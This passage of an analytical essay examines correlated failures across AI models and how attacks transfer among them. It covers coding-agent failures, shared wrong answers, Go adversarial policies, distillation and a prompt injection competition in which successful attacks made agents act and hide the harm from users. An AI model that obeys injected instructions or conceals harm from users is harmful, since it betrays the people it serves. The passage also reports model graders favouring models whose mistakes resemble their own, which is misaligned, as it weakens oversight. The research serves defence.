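Whether the attack is profitable depends on how well an attacker can identify the vulnerable copies from outside, for example by how quickly they place orders. An owner who judged by the average alone would overlook this and conclude that the attack is unprofitable.

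## Checking whether different models make the same mistakes

If a hotel switches to another company's model, the dishonest towel supplier has to fool a model with different weights, which it may never have practiced on. How much this protects the hotel depends partly on whether the two models tend to fail in the same situations. Researchers can study this without an attacker by counting how often different models make the same mistakes in ordinary work.

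### Programs written separately from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. Like spare computers, the extra versions protect well against independent failures but not against a flaw they all share.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

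If program *i* fails a test with probability *p*ᵢ, and failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail the same test is

1 − Πᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one does. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

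In one of the subtler shared faults, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't have been the cause. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same error. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating its findings. The original paper claimed only that voting is less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

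In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write and run code. They tried 23 models in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

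Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several companies' agents. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

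Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. But the groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, which suggests that a single shared mistake caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

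*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24 percent.

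Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Voting among programs written with the same kind of prompt achieved 42 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 44 percent when the programs came from different kinds of prompts. The strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, was right 97 percent of the time, but GPT-OSS alone was right 98 percent of the time. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models then available, so newer ones may share more or fewer failures.

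They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Counting shared failures can therefore miss some shared flaws.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons among many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 percent,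 compared with 13 percent if errors were random.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The most surprising pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

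Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with the same difficulty by adjusting for chance. They started from an existing score,

(*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*),

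where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. Two that are right half the time agree on 50 percent. If the first pair actually agrees on 91 percent and the second on 75 percent, both pairs score 0.5, because each has half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

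Goel and colleagues made two changes. Their measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options instead of only its top choice. Observed agreement on a question is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For questions with *n* options, the expected agreement is

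*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*n* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The second term assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models graded other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A hotel that has one company's model check another's orders should therefore find out how similar their mistakes are, since models from different companies can still make the same ones.

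### What independence would look like

These studies all compare actual agreement with the agreement expected from independent models, but hard questions can create extra agreement between otherwise unrelated models. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and each of two models has a 0.95 chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 0.2 chance on a hard one. Among questions of the same difficulty, the two models' results are independent.

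Each model gets 80 percent of the test right. On average, both models are wrong on 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 of the easy questions and 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 of the hard ones, for a total of 13. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy would expect 100 × 0.2² = 4. The models are both right or both wrong on 86 questions instead of the expected 68, which gives a chance-adjusted agreement score of 0.56.

If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two models' probabilities of being wrong on a given question, and E is the average over questions, then

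P(both wrong) = E[*w*₁] E[*w*₂] + Cov(*w*₁, *w*₂).

In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The covariance is positive whenever questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces this reasoning to Eckhardt and Lee, who used it to explain why separately written programs fail together.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried the objection on the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Garg was also one of the authors of that earlier study.) They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

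Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The method treats each answer option as a separate item, so it also allows for wrong answers that are unusually tempting. With this baseline, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

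Goel and colleagues had considered question difficulty and decided it was not important, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Their finding and that of Jo and colleagues could both be correct, because the two groups asked different questions. Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity increases with capability, while Jo and colleagues were asking how much similarity there is to explain.

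A second experiment by Jo and colleagues makes their result harder to interpret. Their method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of the models under study. They found almost no excess correlation when they included only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. If every model in the data gets a question wrong because of a shared flaw, the method rates the question as hard. In their words, "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the models on Helm are fairly independent or so alike that the method cannot detect their similarity.

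Forecasting shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can be correlated without any common bias. For example, two people who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figure also comes from other research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions.

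Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked which pairs among 38 models share fewer wrong answers than others. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement on each question from the remaining 36 models. To measure how differently two models write, they compressed the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, separately and then together, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. Pairs that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of questions, though the average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for this measure. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for their differences were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by equally capable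 groups.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. An attacker doesn't care whether two models fail because of a shared defect or because the question is hard. Knight and Leveson likewise wrote that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The cause does matter when comparing models with people, because human buyers would also fail on a question that is hard for everyone.

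### Shared algorithms in hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when competing firms share an algorithm, their decisions can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or uses the algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

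For example, take three candidates who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Suppose that each pair of candidates a staff ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. The staff then put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. For the algorithm, let the factor be 0.46 instead of one half, so that it puts the best candidate first 60 percent of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is:

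| The firm uses | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each averages 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would average if neither did. The firm that hires second is left with the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. A separate ranking would have given it a second opinion.

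The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and later work suggests that such losses are often small. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that letting firms choose whether to share a tool does only modest harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results can improve drastically when firms take one another's choices into account instead of just following the algorithm's ranking.

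These averages can hide serious harm to particular people. Bommasani and others described one such harm in 2022, outcome homogenization, in which every employer's system may reject the same applicant. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes the follow-up study, which examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than expected. When one system improved, the benefit went mostly to people the others already served well.

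Kim and colleagues simulated the effect with real résumés. Twenty firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. But an applicant who lacks the necessary skills should be rejected everywhere, so the comparison with random choice exaggerates the harm from similar models.

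### Trading agents that read the same false news

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what similar behavior does to a market. If *N* traders' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term toward zero but has no effect on the second. Ross and colleagues had seven models trade in 64 scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder was correlated across models, and more strongly for more capable ones. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010.

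The baseline problem arises here too. The scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the remaining correlation may come from sensible reactions to the same information. The relationship with capability is based on only seven models.

The researchers then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the model's share of the traders grew, prices followed the true value more closely. The opposite happened when every copy received eight pieces of commentary each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market made up only of these copies, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was neutral.

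This is close to one exploit working on many copies, since anyone who planted the commentary could have bought the asset cheaply. It is weaker evidence about different models, because each market contained only one of the three models tested and every copy read the same commentary by design. All three models were vulnerable to the commentary, but the market runs did not show that more capable models were misled more. Human traders might also have believed eight unanimous reports.

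### From shared mistakes to exploits

Shared mistakes, like similar answers, are useful to an attacker only if the attacker can cause them and benefit from them. For example, if two models both misjudge whether three points fit inside a circle, the mistake could be very useful to an enemy that can choose where its missiles appear on the radar. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to suspect that models share exploitable flaws, but most of the errors in these studies may be useless to an attacker.

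A low correlation on ordinary questions does not prove safety either, because an attacker can search for the rare inputs that fool both models. Suppose a hotel uses one company's model to choose its orders and another company's model to approve them. Suppose also that a random trick has a 1 percent chance of fooling each model and that each try costs $10. If the models fail independently, one trick in 10,000 fools both, and finding one costs about $100,000 on average. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, a trick that fools the first model has about a 21 percent chance of fooling the second, and the average cost falls to about $4,800.

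Using models with independent flaws helps much less when different hotels use different models and neither model checks the other. The supplier can then find a separate trick for each model for about $2,000 in total, as long as it can tell which hotel uses which model or is willing to send both emails to every hotel. If the two models shared every flaw, the supplier would save only the $1,000 it would have spent on the second search.

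This calculation uses the correlation between models' failures on tricks designed to fool them, which may be higher or lower than the correlation for exam answers or contest programs. Measuring it requires testing attacks that work on one model against another.

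## Checking whether one attack works on different models

Suppose one of the 2,000 hotels replaces its purchasing agent with one built on another company's model. The dishonest supplier has tested the towel email only on the old model. If the email also works on the new one, it has transferred, and the switch has not protected the hotel from this exploit.

### Why attacks transfer

Researchers first noticed transfer in programs that classify images. In 2013, Szegedy and others found that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and that the altered picture often fooled other classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the research that followed, lists three kinds of transfer: between models trained on the same data or different parts of it, between different methods of machine learning, and between models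 that do different tasks.

The main explanation for why one attack works on different models comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A classifier learns whatever patterns in its training pictures help it predict the label. Some of these, like the shape of a cat's ear, survive small changes to the picture, but others, like a faint texture, are so fragile that a tiny change can reverse them. Because the fragile patterns are in the data, two classifiers trained on separate samples of similar pictures tend to learn the same ones, and a picture altered to exploit them will fool both. The paper tested this by training several designs of classifier on data in which only one model's fragile patterns were useful for predicting the label. The designs that learned most from these data were the most vulnerable to attacks made against that model.

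*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists other proposed explanations from the same period for why attacks transfer. For example, models may have similar boundaries between categories, or transfer may depend on how similar and how accurate the models are. These explanations are compatible with the models sharing fragile patterns, which would be one reason for their boundaries to be similar.

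That work is old, and its classifiers were far simpler than a language model, but the explanation may still apply. If several companies' models were trained on much the same text, and learned from it that a high "usual price" and a deadline normally come before a purchase, the towel email could work on all of them.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how jailbreaks transfer among 20 language models from three families. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and sampled ten responses to each. They measured the internal similarity of two models by checking, on 10,000 harmless prompts, whether both represent the same prompts as close to each other. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. By this measure of transfer, no highly similar pair scored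 low, though some dissimilar pairs scored high. The measure reflects which jailbreaks transfer but doesn't give the share that do.

Some attacks hardly transfer at all. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change the numbers the model computes internally. Suppose a model turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, φ(*x*), and computes its output as the weighted sum

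*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

A second model could have the whole list of internal numbers rotated, with its weights *w* rotated to match, and still produce the same outputs. An altered input then does the same harm to both models. But the change to the internal numbers that most harms the first model points in an arbitrary direction for the second. If the rotation is random, that change is as likely to help the second model as to harm it, and the average size of its effect is about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the first. For a list of *H* = 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2 percent.

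Their experiments are consistent with this. Attacks on the internal numbers of one language model mostly failed on others. Text attacks could transfer, but the same attack could succeed anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time, depending on which of 14 other models received it. Attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. The towel supplier can only send text, so its exploits are the kind that can transfer.

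### A losing pattern in Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The best Go programs have been far stronger than any person for years, and several organizations have built them separately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. The towel supplier rehearses privately on a rented copy in the same way.

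The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

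The attacker did much worse against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The flaw might seem largely specific to KataGo from these results alone.

Then one of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the pattern without a computer's help. The researcher beat Leela Zero and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the KataGo bot nine free stones, a huge advantage. Other people have since used the pattern against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy.

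The programs therefore shared the flaw even though the original exploit rarely transferred. The attacking program chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong against other opponents, whereas a person who understood the pattern could adapt. Similarly, if a towel email fails on a second model, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. A supplier who understands why the email worked on the first model may need only a few tries to find a wording that works on the second.

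Separately built programs may have had the same flaw because they shared a design, the convolutional network, which builds up its judgment of the board from small neighborhoods and might misjudge a large ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, to about the level of top human players. The original attacker had never played a program of this type, but it won 2.5 percent of games when the new program used 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78 percent of games, even when its opponent used 65,536 visits. The convolutional design was therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be self-play, because a program trained only on games against itself may never learn to handle the ring. They didn't test this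 directly.

KataGo's developer has tried to remove the flaw. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 percent, began from positions in which the ring was already forming. The results below come from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the Go researchers:

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
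|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% (of 50 games) |
| May 2023 | Original after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |

The defense worked against the exact attacker it was built for, but attackers with more training found variations of the attack that a person would barely notice. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an improved attacker. The final version usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent at 512 visits but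 only 4 percent at 4,096. The defenses did make attacks harder, especially against a program that searches deeply.

According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. His remark agrees with the experiments, but it is not itself a test.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The suspected cause, self-play, may not apply in the same way to language models, which learn mainly from text that people wrote. Language models trained on text from a common source could still share blind spots.

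### Counting the inputs that break a pool

Transfer between two models doesn't show how exposed a whole market is. Ten models might all fall to one input, or each might need its own. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October 2026, propose a measure that separates these cases. For a pool of *M* models, it is

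(the fewest distinct inputs that together break at least a share 1 − δ of the pool) / *M*.

Here δ is the share of models that the attacker is willing to leave unbroken. A low score means that a few inputs are enough to break the rest, so the models share flaws. If no set of inputs can break that many models, the score is 1 by definition.

Take a pool of four models, A, B, C and D, for which only three inputs work:

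| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | C and D |
| 3 | B and C |

Inputs 1 and 2 together break the whole pool, so the score for δ = 0 is 2/4 = 0.5. Any one input breaks half the pool, so the score for δ = 0.5 is 1/4 = 0.25. If a single input broke all four models, the score for δ = 0 would be 0.25, and if each model needed a separate input, it would be 1. An attacker can break every model in all these pools, so testing one model at a time would give the same result for each pool.

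If each of the four models ran the purchasing agents of 500 hotels, the supplier would need two emails to reach all 2,000.

The exact score is very hard to compute for a realistic pool because nobody can try every possible input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The result can be too high. In the example, if the search found input 3 first, it would still need inputs 1 and 2 for models A and D, and would report three inputs when two are enough. The search can also miss inputs that work. The published figures are therefore upper bounds.

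A score of 1 is also ambiguous, since four models that nobody can break get the same score as four that can each be broken by a different input. Reports need to include each model's own attack success rate alongside the score.

The first experiment used pools of 20 classifiers of handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the classifiers differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In a second pool, they also differed in their training data and training methods, and in a third they differed in design as well. Average accuracy was between 98.0 and 99.2 percent in every pool. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 5 percent of its range, attacking the most diverse pool took substantially more distinct inputs than attacking either of the other two. The most diverse pool kept an advantage when larger changes were allowed.

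That advantage could shrink even if the classifiers' designs stayed the same. The researchers trained 20 classifiers of the most diverse kind on 240,000 images that a single "teacher" classifier had labeled. Far fewer inputs could then break 85 percent of the pool, although the classifiers were hardly any easier to break individually.

### Distillation from a common teacher

Developers of language models commonly use distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Distillation can pass on a flaw through subliminal learning, which requires the two models to share a base model. Other ways of passing on a flaw may not require this.

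Angell and colleagues distilled models across families, for example from a Llama model to a Qwen model. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, along with some of the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a jailbreak. The two models still became more similar internally, and jailbreaks made for the student worked better on the teacher than before. Because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, this is better evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer than their comparison of existing models. Someone could also use this method to make a better copy for practicing attacks, by collecting a target model's answers to harmless requests.

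Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured the effect on whole pools. They took six models (five from the Qwen family and one Llama) and eight models from five developers. They trained both pools on output from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on output from Anthropic's Claude Opus. (The paper gives the version as 4.5 in some places and 4.6 in others.) For 100 harmful requests, they searched for the fewest attacks that would get a harmful answer from a given share of the pool. The averages were:

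| Pool | Share broken | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Most of the drop came with the first teacher for the full pool of eight models, but with the second teacher for the six. An attacker targeting only half of the six models needed about one input even before distillation, perhaps because five of the six were closely related.

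The numbers could fall for reasons other than shared flaws. A model that complies with an unmodified harmful request counts as broken without any attack, so the average may drop because the models refuse less often. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals whoever the teacher is, and comparing the same models before and after fine-tuning can't separate that from the effect of having a common teacher. Training each model on a different teacher's output would be a useful control. The six original models also had no safety training, so breaking them means less.

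A third pool, of ten small models, gives some evidence that the change is more than each model becoming weaker individually. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the score for breaking 85 percent of the pool fell by 15.0 percent, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent. The pool's score also began to fall earlier in training than the average did. But the two measures have different scales, so a larger percentage fall in one does not prove that the models share more flaws.

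The tests always used each model's most likely output, so the results don't account for random sampling. In a real deployment, an input that "broke" a model in these tests would succeed with some probability each time it was replayed on a copy.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in such attacks. Gray Swan AI, which also organized the 2025 competition on AI agents, ran it with a prize fund of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to get an assistant that was checking a user's email to mark a message about an important deadline as read.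 In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid from the user that anything had gone wrong.

In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2 percent. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once more on all 13 models in the competition and on two others. Three of the 13 and one of the added models can't read images, so they were not tested on some scenarios. The attacks worked 2.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. Sixteen percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody had attacked in the competition.

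The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The selection included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. On each of the other models, between 44 and 81 percent of these attacks worked. The lowest rate, 44 percent, is about 19 attacks if all 44 were run on that model. With so few attacks, its 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 58 percent, and it would be wider if the same participants wrote several of them.

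Attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Of 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 percent worked on the more vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 1 to 5 percent of the time and on every other model more than 10 percent of the time.

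Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, one that other models share. The pattern may also arise partly because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Some of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have begun as attacks on weaker models. Image classifiers offer only a partial precedent. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks made against a slightly robust classifier transferred better than those made against an ordinary one, but when the attacks were meant to cause any wrong label, this benefit declined as the classifier became more robust.

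The asymmetry matters for a hotel that uses one model to place orders and another to approve them. The supplier would do best to test exploits on the tougher model. If 44 to 81 percent of the exploits that fool it also fool the other, the supplier needs an average of only 1.2 to 2.3 of them to find one that works on both, and the weaker model adds little protection. The earlier example, with its correlation of 0.2, assumed a chance of 21 percent. The real chance could be lower than 44 to 81 percent because the two models receive different questions.

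As in the 2025 competition, the success rates are calculated over all attempts, including failed drafts, so they don't measure what share of a model's copies an attack would break. The 0.5 percent rate for Claude Opus 4.5 does not mean that an attacker facing a million copies could expect to break 5,000.

The reruns on the original model are more relevant to an attacker. When the researchers repeated attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. For copies in the same scenario, that implies an average replay success rate of at least 0.5, so a typical finished attack might work on 500,000 of a million copies on the first attempt. But with only one rerun per attack, we can't tell whether every attack works half the time or half of them work every time. The difference matters because an attacker who can test attacks beforehand would keep the reliable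 ones.

The transfer percentages are ambiguous in the same way. They also come from tests that kept the scenario the same, so they don't show what would happen if the copies had different instructions. Some attacks evidently work despite such differences. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant included successes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Like the template from the 2025 competition, this group was exceptional, and the next most widely successful group succeeded in eight scenarios.

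The setting favored the attackers in several respects. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action the agent had to take. The towel supplier, by contrast, sees neither the hotel's instructions nor what the agent has just read. The organizers also asked for the providers' filters to be turned off, and ten of the 13 models ran without reasoning first. In the only direct comparison, 30 percent of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 when it reasoned and 35 percent when it did not.

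Other conditions made the attackers' task harder. They had to succeed in one message, whereas a supplier can build up trust over several deals. The agent also had to hide the harm, but an overpriced towel order can appear openly in the hotel's records if nobody checks the price.

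## Checking the contrast with varied human beings

A hotel that distrusts every model could give its purchasing back to a person. Whether this would protect it from the towel email depends on how much people vary in what fools them. People share many weaknesses, and some frauds pay even when nearly everyone resists.

### Weaknesses that people share

Optical illusions are the clearest example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and most people still see the difference after measuring the lines. Some errors of judgment are also common. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People often answer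 that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Many people also accept whatever option someone has preselected. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared models with people who had played a game in an earlier experiment. Players chose among baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was in them. People took a certain basket 51 percent of the time, but 88 percent when the game offered it as the default. Accepting the default was sensible in this game, since people earned more points when there was one, but the habit becomes a weakness when whoever sets the default profits from it.

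Employers can also make their staff more alike. Suppose a hotel chain instructs its buyers, in a purchasing manual, to accept any offer at least 20 percent below the "usual price". The towel email would work on every buyer who follows the manual, whatever their temperament. The manual has much the same effect as a shared system prompt, and a supplier who had once worked for the chain would know the rule.

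Mass-mailed fraud doesn't need a common weakness. If a million emails cost $100 to send and one recipient in 100,000 loses $50, the fraudster takes in $500. The break-even condition for copies also applies to people, with the share who fall for the trick, *h*, in place of the replay success rate, *s*.

### Phishing trials

Some of the best figures for *h* come from a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical center, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Between January and October 2023, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails, one in each of eight months. The trial used ten different emails, sent in one of four randomly assigned orders. The researchers counted a click on the email's link as a failure. Four randomly chosen groups received different kinds of training after a click, and a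 control group received none.

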